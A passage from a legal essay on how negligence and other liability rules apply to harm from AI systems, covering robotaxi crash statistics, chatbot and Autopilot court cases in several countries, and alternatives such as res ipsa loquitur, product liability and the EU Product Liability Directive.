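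Shared failures also make the result depend on the period the court chooses. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and normally injures 50 people, a rate of 0.5 per million miles. One afternoon, a bad update injures another 300. The rate for that year is 3.5, which fails Diamantis's test if the bar is 2.8. Over ten otherwise normal years, the rate is 0.8, which passes, so the 300 people would receive nothing.

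A safety feature can make bad driving software look safe. Koopman and Widen imagine self-driving cars with a death rate 10% below that of the general fleet, entirely because they have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The software drives worse than a person would in the same car, so people would be safer if they kept the automatic braking and drove themselves. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. To detect it, a court would have to compare the software with people driving similarly equipped cars.

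For these reasons Koopman and Widen add conditions to positive risk balance, including compliance with industry safety standards and correction of particular dangers. In the United States, NHTSA's recalls already concern specific hazardous behaviour, and Waymo has had recalls over towed vehicles and school buses despite its overall record.

Some people doubt that positive risk balance is necessary. They would tolerate extra deaths now if early deployment led to much safer cars sooner. Koopman and Widen object that this endangers today's road users for the benefit of future ones, with no guarantee that the benefit will arrive. The public may want far more than a positive balance. In a survey they cite, people would tolerate self-driving cars that were four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept only a risk a hundred times lower.

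### How many miles are enough

Deaths are so rare that a fleet has to drive a very long way before its record says much about them. Koopman and Widen use the 2022 American figure of about one death per 74 million miles. If a fleet were exactly that dangerous, and its fatal crashes were independent of one another, its chance of driving *m* million miles without a death would be:

P(no deaths) = e^(−*m*/74)

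That chance falls to 5% when *m* is 74 × ln 20, or about 222. So a fleet must drive about 222 million miles without a death before anyone can say with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as the American average. A single death would raise the requirement to about 351 million miles.

The number of miles a fleet must drive without a death to demonstrate its safety depends on the benchmark. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, assumes a benchmark of one death per 100 million miles, which requires about 300 million miles without a death. Britain's rate of one death per 192 million miles would require about 575 million. Showing that a fleet was twice as safe as the American average would require 443 million.

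Gathering enough miles to judge the death rate may take years, and by then the company may have replaced the software that drove most of those miles. Injuries are much more common, so a comparison of injury rates becomes reliable sooner.

### What the crash figures show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes involving an injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 95% fewer involving a serious injury or death. These figures include crashes that were not the taxi's fault. The 95% figure is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. Because it combines deaths with serious injuries, it does not show whether Waymo has met the mileage requirement for deaths alone.

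The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes involving self-driving cars, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. To account for this difference in the statistics, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used a reasonable person test. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 22% of them to the police.

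Waymo's driverless taxis had 64 of those crashes over about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive puts Waymo's rate at 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), injury crashes were 81% less frequent. The difference in all reportable crashes varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Other cars also rear-ended Waymo's taxis 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers, which is evidence against the suspicion that the taxis cause such crashes by braking unexpectedly.

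IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company because the others do not publish enough mileage data. A legislature that adopted Diamantis's test would first have to require them to publish more.

The result can also depend on which human drivers the machine is compared with. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found in *Do time of day and day of week matter* that Waymo drives more than most people do late at night and in crowded areas, where crashes are more frequent. People with the same driving pattern would crash between 1.41 and 1.71 times as often as the general population. A taxi service with this pattern that crashed 1.3 times as often as the general population would therefore look less safe than human drivers, even though it crashed less often than people driving in the same places at the same hours.

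When there are few crashes to count, a single one can decide the comparison. A 2026 report from Hunter College and the organisation Open Plans put Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Changing Lanes, a newsletter that disputes the finding, notes that one incident accounted for a third of the statistical case.

Zipper (January 2026) maintained in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was open. The IIHS study makes that position hard to defend for injuries involving Waymo's taxis in the cities the study covered. The evidence on deaths is still limited, and we can infer little about Waymo's competitors from a good result for Waymo.

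### From a rate to a single accident

The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, responded to the IIHS study by saying that people should judge these vehicles by data from millions of miles, not by an isolated incident, according to a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive. That is good advice for a regulator deciding whether to license a fleet, but a court hearing an injury claim has to decide only the incident before it.

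A fleet's low rate of harm does not excuse careless driving on one occasion, just as a clean record would not excuse a person. As Koopman and Widen put it, someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". A low rate might help a company when the facts are uncertain, for instance if no video exists and the parties disagree about who had the green light, but not when a camera has recorded the taxi driving into a pickup.

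A high rate does not prove fault in a single accident either. Suppose the bar is 2.8 injuries per million miles and an AI causes four. Only 1.2 of those four injuries, or 30%, exceed the bar. Without other evidence, any particular victim has a 30% chance that their injury is one of the excess ones, less than the civil standard of proof requires. The AI's rate would have to be more than double the bar before a typical victim could meet that standard. Some American courts have reasoned this way about drugs and chemicals, requiring evidence that exposure at least doubled the risk of the claimant's illness.

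Diamantis's test avoids this difficulty by making a company that fails it pay for all the accidents its AI causes. In practice, companies whose AI has a rate of harm above the threshold are strictly liable, and companies below it are immune. The test is still called negligence, but the court no longer examines anyone's conduct in the accident.

Rates are more useful for judging the decision to put a system into service. A hospital that bought a program with twice its doctors' error rate would struggle to defend the purchase, and a taxi company could cite a low injury rate to show that putting its cars on the road was reasonable. A family whose child was hit beside a school bus should ask how often the cars pass stopped buses rather than how often they crash overall.

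### What the injured person is owed

The best argument for paying injured people nothing is that if a fleet lowers each person's chance of injury, each person would have a reason to agree to it before knowing who would get hurt. The argument fails for anyone whose risk has risen, such as the children at the school bus. It also doesn't justify making the person who gets hurt bear the whole loss when everyone else benefits.

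Diamantis worries that strict liability would slow innovation. Waymo's figures suggest that a much safer fleet could afford to pay, with about 180 injury crashes where average drivers would have had about 1,020. If Waymo paid for all 180, including those it did not cause, and human drivers were liable for only half of theirs, Waymo would still pay for about a third as many crashes as the drivers would. The worry is more serious for a system only 10% safer than people. If its operator had to pay for every injury while people paid only for those they caused carelessly, the system could cost more to insure than the drivers it replaced.

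Abbott's second step deals with that problem, because once a system has proved safer than people, the company pays only when the system drives carelessly. If an error no human would make injured someone, that person would still have a strong claim, and the company's low rate of harm would not reduce it.

*Just Strict Liability* would require payment more often. It argues that people owe one another care, and that if someone delegates this care to a machine that cannot perceive or act as a human would, they wrong anyone it injures, even if using the machine was reasonable. The argument fits the Phoenix collisions, where the taxis failed to respond to something any driver would have understood. It is less convincing when a car brakes sooner than any person could have and still hits someone.

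## What courts have decided

Courts have ruled on few cases of harm from strange machine behaviour, and most of the rulings are not about negligence. The best-known cases concern chatbots that gave false answers, a trading program that sold at an absurd price, and a car that ran into a parked truck. In each, the judges or jurors mainly examined what a company or a programmer had done. No court calculated the machine's rate of harm or compared the machine with a careful person, although one dissenting judge came close to making that comparison.

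### An airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But Air Canada did not accept claims after the journey, as it explained on another page of its site, which the chatbot's reply linked to. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights between Vancouver and Toronto, applied for the reduction within a week, and spent months asking for a refund, which the airline refused.

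In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Courts are usually reluctant to compensate purely financial loss, but this tort is an exception.

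Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also thought it reasonable for a customer to rely on the chatbot's answer, since customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

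Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but he did not say what the airline should have done differently. Air Canada had not told him what kind of chatbot it used or how anyone had checked it, so he came close to inferring carelessness from the wrong answer alone. That may be fair when only the defendant knows what precautions it took and offers no evidence of them, but other companies can learn little from the decision about how much checking would be enough.

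A person could also have made this mistake, since a call-centre worker who half remembered the policy might have told Moffatt the same thing. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI or gave scripted replies. The case is good authority that a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, though a small-claims decision does not bind other courts. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

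A German court reached a similar result in 2026 without considering whether the defendants had been careful. A chatbot on a beauty treatment company's website falsely told consumers that the two doctors who run the company were specialists in aesthetic medicine or surgery (DLA Piper, 2026). A consumer organisation sued under the law against misleading commercial practices. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors responsible regardless of the data behind the chatbot, rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, and prohibited the false claims. German law does not require fault for an order of this kind, so thorough testing of the chatbot would not have been a defence.

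### A developer that knew its system made things up

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI over a false statement ChatGPT made to one journalist. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that the journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint in an unrelated lawsuit, and it replied that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement. Walters was not a party to that lawsuit, and a human summarizing the complaint would not have added a defendant who wasn't in it. The journalist worked out within about an hour and a half that the summary was false, and never published it.

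Walters sued for defamation, but negligence was still part of the case. In American law, a private person suing for defamation generally has to prove that the defendant was at least negligent. A public figure has to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or probably false. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) argued that Walters was a nationally known public figure, and the court agreed.

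In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, ending the case without a trial because the evidence could not support a verdict against the company. Her first reason was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes her finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist that it sometimes gives inaccurate information. In this part of the ruling the reasonable person is the reader, and the warnings affected what such a reader would believe.

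Cason's second reason was that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. Walters argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason replied that this argument would put OpenAI at fault simply for operating ChatGPT, whatever precautions it took. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done but had none, while OpenAI had an expert who described its work to reduce false output. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that a claimant who could not show ordinary negligence could not show actual malice either.

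A developer could still be found negligent over fabrication despite the ruling. Walters relied on the general knowledge that ChatGPT makes things up, and the only precaution that knowledge suggests is withdrawing the product. The burden of doing so, B in Hand's formula, would be the whole value of the service. A claimant would have a stronger case with a less burdensome precaution, such as an extra check before the system accuses a named person of a crime, and an expert who could testify that it works. Someone who had reported a false accusation and then saw ChatGPT repeat it would have a stronger case still.

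A third reason the claim failed was that Walters had suffered no loss. According to a brief filed in the Superior Court of Gwinnett County (2025), the court had refused to dismiss the claim in January 2024. That ruling showed only that Walters might have a case if the allegations were true. It did not establish that developers were liable for hallucinations, and the claim failed within 16 months.

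### The university campus in Hangzhou

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China was more specific about what a developer has to do. On 29 June 2025, Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him inaccurate information about one of the university's campuses. When he corrected it, the chatbot insisted that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It admitted the mistake only after he pasted in the university's own admissions information, and then suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

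According to a report in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报, *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), the court reasoned that the offer of compensation did not bind the company because an AI system cannot make promises in law and the company had never indicated that it would stand behind such statements. The court also reasoned that a user could not reasonably rely on a promise that a chatbot had generated at random.

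The court then applied fault liability rather than strict product liability. It considered the chatbot a service, not a product, because the chatbot has no specific purpose and nobody could set a workable quality standard for its answers. The court also reasoned that the information was not usually very dangerous, that strict liability might hold back the industry, and that providers cannot adequately foresee or control what their systems generate. Abungu draws nearly the opposite conclusion from this unpredictability, because he regards it as something developers chose.

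Under the court's test, the provider of a chatbot has three duties:

- It must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits.
- It must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, and give specific warnings at the right moment when a question involves serious interests.
- It must use the technical measures common in the industry to make answers more accurate.

The company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and on the screen where people type. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before it answers. The court therefore found that the company had taken reasonable care. Liang said he had been misled and had missed a chance to apply, but he offered no proof, and the court found that the wrong answer had not materially affected his decision.

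Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on the case for the newspaper, explains that a provider is at fault as soon as its system produces illegal content, but only has to make a reasonable effort to ensure accuracy. The duty on illegal content is effectively strict liability, while the duty on accuracy leaves users to bear the harm from most fabrications. The judge who heads the tribunal concerned advised the public to treat chatbots as aids and not as authorities.

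The third duty depends on industry custom. A provider has to make its service as reliable as the market average, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons. That is easier to satisfy than the rule in The T.J. Hooper, under which a court can find a whole industry careless. The Chinese court added that services in fields such as healthcare, counselling and emotional companionship must meet higher technical requirements. King & Wood Mallesons consider it an open question what those requirements would be if a false answer contributed to someone's death.

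Neither side appealed, so the ruling is final, although the court had not published the full judgment by February 2026. Like Walters, Liang could not prove any loss and would have lost the case even if the company had been careless. Neither court has yet had to apply its view of reasonable care to a case where someone was badly hurt.

The different outcome for Air Canada makes sense, even though the errors were similar. The airline's chatbot answered questions about the airline's own rules, and the company could have checked those answers against a single page. A general-purpose chatbot answers questions about everything, and the Hangzhou court thought reviewing every answer was technically unrealistic. As far as the decision shows, Moffatt also received no warning that the chatbot might be wrong.

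### Trades at 250 times the market price

In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), a contract case, Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose mind matters when no person was involved at the time, a question negligence courts will also face. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 its staff failed to make necessary changes to its systems. This cut its trading program off from outside prices, and most of the offers on the exchange disappeared. The exchange then automatically closed some customers' positions, buying the currency ether at whatever price was available.

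The remaining offers came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its program had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when it lacked market data. The customers therefore paid roughly 250 times the going rate of about 0.04 bitcoin. No human trader would have knowingly agreed to that price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

Quoine's main defence was mistake, which can defeat a contract if one side was mistaken about its terms and the other side knew. Because two programs had made the trades, the majority considered what B2C2's programmer knew from the time he wrote its program until the trades took place. They asked whether he had set the price knowing, or having reason to know, that only someone making a mistake would accept it. He had chosen it to protect the firm in unusual conditions, not to exploit other people's errors. The majority also thought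 the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange worked, not about the terms of the trades. Quoine lost on the contract claim but won its appeal on a separate claim for breach of trust.

Lord Mance dissented and would have let Quoine reverse the trades. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of them, and such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. His test is a contract-law version of Widen and Koopman's computer driver, because it imagines a sensible person in the machine's place to supply the judgment the machine lacked.

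The majority's approach works for B2C2's program because a person had typed in the number 10. The trial judge had stressed that both programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output, and left more advanced AI for later cases. If a learned system had arrived at the price by itself, the programmer might have had no view about it for a court to examine. That would matter less in negligence, where a court can consider what a developer ought to have known as well as what the developer knew.

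### Benavides v. Tesla

The largest award came from a fatal crash near Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at the end of the road at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

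McGee's mistake was an ordinary human one, but the car's behaviour was stranger. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that the car's system had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not sound an alarm or apply the emergency brakes. A person who had seen all of that would have braked. The claimants' expert, Missy Cummings, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed independently. Tesla's explanation was that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control.

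#### The claims that reached the jury

The claimants sued for defects in design, manufacture and warnings under strict product liability, and for negligent misrepresentation. They did not claim that Tesla had negligently failed to warn, so the case is not a negligence precedent, although people often discuss it as one. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the misrepresentation claim before trial because Tesla owed the claimants no direct duty, according to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a commentary from a defence law firm. Moffatt had succeeded with the same tort, but the two bystanders in this case had not relied on Tesla's statements.

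The claimants also argued that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects, since experts had not settled how to classify them. Bloom rejected this because a manufacturing defect in Florida is a flaw in a particular item, and every car of the same model had the same design. The claims about design and warnings remained.

In Florida, a product's design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. The second test resembles Hand's formula. Tesla's *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) summarizes the three defects that the claimants alleged: Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads like this one, it did not do enough to keep them attentive, and its emergency braking did not respond to objects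 outside the car's lane.

The evidence for the first two was easy to understand. Under the owner's manual, drivers were to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on a county road where people often walked. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in the three months he had owned the car. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and resuming Autopilot. Tesla had recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

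The reasonable person standard did apply to the claim about warnings, because a manufacturer need not warn of a danger that would be obvious to a reasonable person. Tesla said the danger was driving without watching the road, which every driver knows is dangerous. Bloom described it more specifically, as relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision. She thought jurors could disagree about whether that danger was obvious, given the name "Autopilot" and Tesla's public claims about its safety. As with foreseeability, the result depended largely on how the court described the danger.

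Bloom did not accept the warnings as adequate either. The on-screen messages told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but not that they might otherwise kill someone, so she regarded them as instructions. The manual did mention injury and death. McGee had never read it, which would normally have ended this part of the claim, but Cummings testified that the manual was hard to find on the car's touchscreen.

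#### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla, and Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) gives McGee's share as the other 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports the sums that Tesla had to pay:

| | Award against Tesla |
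|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides Leon's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |

Tesla's share of the compensation is one-third of about $129 million. The jurors could award it without finding that anyone at Tesla had been careless, but to award the punitive damages they had to find conduct far worse than carelessness.

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee was the only cause of the crash, that the claimants' experts had not named any car from 2019 with all the features they wanted, and that none could have prevented the collision. She refused in February 2026, concluding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). She had explained before trial that a crash can have several legal causes. The experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without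 Autopilot, but a juror could think he would have paid more attention if the car had made him.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other business groups, supports Tesla with an argument from custom. It says that the missing features were not standard in 2019 and that Florida law judges a design by the knowledge of its time. The brief adds that braking for objects outside the lane could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. That is a reasonable objection to the third alleged defect, but it has little force against the first two, since preventing Autopilot from running on an unsuitable road does not make a car brake unexpectedly.

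The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The reduction would leave about $128 million in punitive damages and a total of around $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

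### Do courts look past the strange error?

In most of these cases, the court spent little time on why the machine had failed. Nobody had to explain why ChatGPT named Walters or why the Tesla did not brake. Cason and the judges in Hangzhou considered warnings and efforts to improve accuracy. The majority in Singapore considered why a programmer had chosen a number, and the evidence in Florida was largely about where Tesla let people use Autopilot and how it kept them attentive. Judges and jurors can assess such choices with ordinary reasoning.

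The pattern is less firm than it looks. Rivers did not identify any choice that Air Canada got wrong, and the court in Hamm did not need to. Courts also respond to the arguments in front of them, and claimants' lawyers would rather show a jury a missing warning than a neural network they cannot explain. In Benavides, one of the three alleged defects was the car's failure to brake for the Tahoe. The size of the award does not show which defect persuaded the jurors, so some may have reasoned simply that a car that detects a truck should stop.

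The strangeness of an error sometimes matters. When a machine's output harms someone who believes it, a bizarre answer can help the defendant, because a sensible person would not have relied on it. Liang could not reasonably count on 100,000 yuan from a chatbot, but Moffatt could count on a refund rule that sounded like any other airline's. A plausible fabrication is therefore a greater legal risk to a company than an absurd one. This reasoning does not carry over to physical injuries such as the one that killed Benavides Leon, who did not rely on anything and would have died even if the error had been easy to understand.

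Warnings also worked better for chatbot developers than for Tesla. Warning readers can stop a false statement from doing harm, as it probably did with the journalist. But a warning to a driver protects a pedestrian only if the driver obeys it, and Tesla's own records showed that McGee did not. If a company can see that users ignore its warnings, restricting what users can do becomes the more obvious precaution.

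The courts disagreed most about how much industry practice should count. The claims against OpenAI and the Chinese company failed partly because nobody showed that either company did less than others in its industry. The Florida jury held Tesla liable for leaving out features that, according to Tesla, no competitor had combined in one car. The appeal could settle how much industry practice should count in Florida design claims, but not in negligence generally.

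### What settlements have left undecided

Of the five main cases, only Moffatt ended with someone liable in negligence, for $650.88. None of the five produced a negligence award for a physical injury. Defendants have good reasons to settle such claims, since the injuries are serious and a judgment could affect every similar claim.

A 2018 case came closest to testing whether a machine can drive negligently. Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist, collided with a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt in San Francisco after it abandoned a lane change. He sued General Motors, alleging that the car itself had driven carelessly. In its reply, General Motors accepted that the car had to use reasonable care but denied that the car had failed to do so. The parties settled within months, so no judge decided whether a car can owe such a duty or what reasonable care would mean for it. The Cruise crash also ended in a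 settlement, so no jury decided whether the first impact was avoidable.

Most claims over Autopilot have ended without a verdict too. Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) notes that courts had dismissed many similar cases and Tesla had settled others before trial. Two juries in California found for Tesla in 2023. Tesla turned down an offer to settle the Florida case, which led to the $243 million verdict, for $60 million.

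Claims about chatbots have followed the same course. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue negligence and product liability claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used heavily before he killed himself. The judge had to assume the allegations were true, so the ruling established only that such a claim could exist. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025, a few months after Walters lost, Meta settled a defamation claim over its chatbot's false statements about the activist Robby Starbuck.

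The most important case yet to be decided involves a developer that did everything these courts asked for. Suppose a company warned its users, restricted the system to suitable tasks, tested it at least as well as its competitors tested theirs, and had no earlier sign of trouble, but the system then made a mistake no attentive person would make and permanently disabled a stranger. Under the reasoning in Walters and Hangzhou, the company would probably defeat a negligence claim, but under Widen and Koopman's test it would lose.

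## Rules that do not depend on the reasonable person

Suppose a delivery firm buys a driverless van. The developer tested it more thoroughly than its competitors test theirs, the firm keeps it on approved streets and installs every update, and nobody has seen it malfunction. One clear afternoon the van leaves the road and hits a woman waiting for a bus, leaving her permanently unable to walk. Engineers study the data for months and cannot explain why it happened. No attentive driver would have done this, but neither company was careless, so an ordinary negligence claim against either would fail.

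Several other rules might help her. They differ in what she would have to prove, who would pay, and what the payer would have reason to change.

### Letting the accident speak for itself

Res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", lets a court infer negligence from an accident that does not ordinarily happen without it. In Byrne v Boadle (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say what anyone inside had done wrong. The court held that barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless, so it was up to the owner to explain the accident.

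A van on the pavement looks much like a barrel falling from a window. But the inference depends on how much more often careless companies have such accidents than careful ones, and a strange accident may be about as likely with either. Suppose one developer in ten is careless, and careless developers' vans mount the pavement 100 times as often as careful developers' vans. The chance that a careless developer made the van in a given accident is:

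(0.1 × 100) / (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 92%

If careless developers' vans do it only three times as often, the chance is:

(0.1 × 3) / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) = 25%

In the second case, the accident is still evidence because it raises the chance of carelessness from 10% to 25%, but a claimant needs more than 50%.

*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) suggests that courts could infer liability for AI injuries without direct evidence of fault. Courts can make this inference about human drivers because everyone knows that cars usually end up on pavements when the driver is drunk, distracted or going too fast. Nobody has comparable experience of learned systems, and even well-tested ones make bizarre mistakes, so an expert would have to tell the court what usually causes such errors.

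A defendant can also rebut the inference with evidence of care, which this developer has. The court might struggle, too, to decide whether to infer carelessness by the developer, which wrote the software, or by the firm, which maintained the van. Res ipsa loquitur would therefore probably not help the woman. It is more useful against a company that will not say what it did, and it gives companies a reason to keep records and investigate their failures.

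### Defective products

The woman could also bring a product liability claim over the van itself. American courts use two main tests for a defective design, both of which came up in Benavides.

The consumer expectations test suits errors no human would make, because jurors can recognise them without understanding the software. In Soule v. General Motors (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the test to failures that people can judge from everyday experience, such as cars that explode while idling at stoplights. A driverless van that drives onto the pavement in good weather seems to fall within that limit. A program that recommends the wrong cancer drug probably does not, because ordinary people do not know how often such a program should be right.

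Other courts require a reasonable alternative design. The woman's expert could provide one without repairing the neural network, by proposing a separate device that stops the van whenever a wheel leaves the road. But if the developer had already fitted the best such device available, she would lose, just as she would in negligence.

Some American courts also let a jury infer a defect from the accident, without proof of what the defect was. This is easier to infer than carelessness, because the developer's records do not show that the van worked properly, even if they show that its engineers were careful.

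The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would apply these ideas to AI nationwide. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that the bill treats AI systems as products and generally requires people who claim a design was defective to prove that a reasonable alternative existed. According to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, they could instead show that the design was manifestly unreasonable, or ask the court to infer a defect from the kind of accident. That inference would be the woman's best chance. The developer would normally pay, but according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, a deployer could also be liable in some circumstances, such as after substantially modifying the system.

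The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) objected that the bill would make companies spend more time and money on safety before releasing their tools. That is the bill's purpose, so the objection is persuasive only if the extra work costs more than the injuries it prevents.

### The European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on a local device or a remote server, but the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The previous directive, from 1985, still governs claims over older products.

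The woman would have to prove her injury, a defect and a causal link between them, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its release. The manufacturer is liable, and if it is outside the EU, she can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's representative in Europe.

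The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. If the woman presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. It must also presume one if an obvious malfunction, such as a van crossing a pavement for no reason, caused the damage in ordinary use. For less obvious failures, such as a wrong diagnosis, a court must presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

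The developer's best defence would be that nobody could have discovered the defect. The developer would have to show that, throughout the time the van was under its control, even the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available was not enough to reveal the defect. This is harder than proving reasonable care, because a method known only to a few researchers could defeat the defence even if no ordinary developer used it.

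A v National Blood Authority (2001), an English case, shows how courts might limit the defence. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions before any test could find the virus in donated blood. The judge, applying the law based on the 1985 directive, rejected the defence because doctors knew that some blood was infected. The woman could argue that developers likewise know that learned systems sometimes fail in bizarre ways. The developer would reply that hepatitis, unlike "bizarre failure", was a specific danger. As with foreseeability, the result would depend on how broadly the court described the danger.

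The outcome could also depend on the country. Member states may exclude this defence under certain conditions, and Finland and Luxembourg excluded it under the old directive. Each state must write the new rules into its own law by 9 December 2026, and some may be late. France was almost ten years late with the 1985 directive. A directive does not bind private companies directly, so a claimant in a country that misses the deadline has to rely on the existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

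### Answering for an employee or an animal

Lior would extend vicarious liability to AI and make the system's "principal" pay, meaning whoever has the most power to influence the system by monitoring, supervising and guiding it. Lior expects this to be the developer at first, and increasingly the operator as use of AI spreads. If several parties share control, the victim could recover the full amount from any of them. The argument for making a principal pay is stronger for AI than for employees, because an AI system has no money of its own.

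An employer is not liable for what an employee does on business of their own. Lior thinks an AI system cannot have business of its own because it exists only to carry out the tasks people give it, even when it does so in a way nobody intended. If so, the developer could not argue that driving on pavements was never part of the van's job.

But vicarious liability still depends on the reasonable person, because the court first has to decide that the van drove badly. The woman would win easily, as she would under Widen and Koopman's rule, but a patient harmed by a program that does something no doctor can do would still have no human standard to compare it with.

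Liability for animals is a better model in that respect, because it does not depend on whether the animal behaved reasonably. At common law, the keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for the harm it does, while the keeper of a dog or a horse is strictly liable only after learning that the animal is dangerous. English legislation now makes a similar distinction. In Mirvahedy v Henley (2003), a group of frightened horses broke out of their field, and one collided with a car on a main road. The keepers had fenced the field with reasonable care, but the House of Lords held them liable by three votes to two. Horses do not normally bolt like that, but the keepers knew that frightened horses do.

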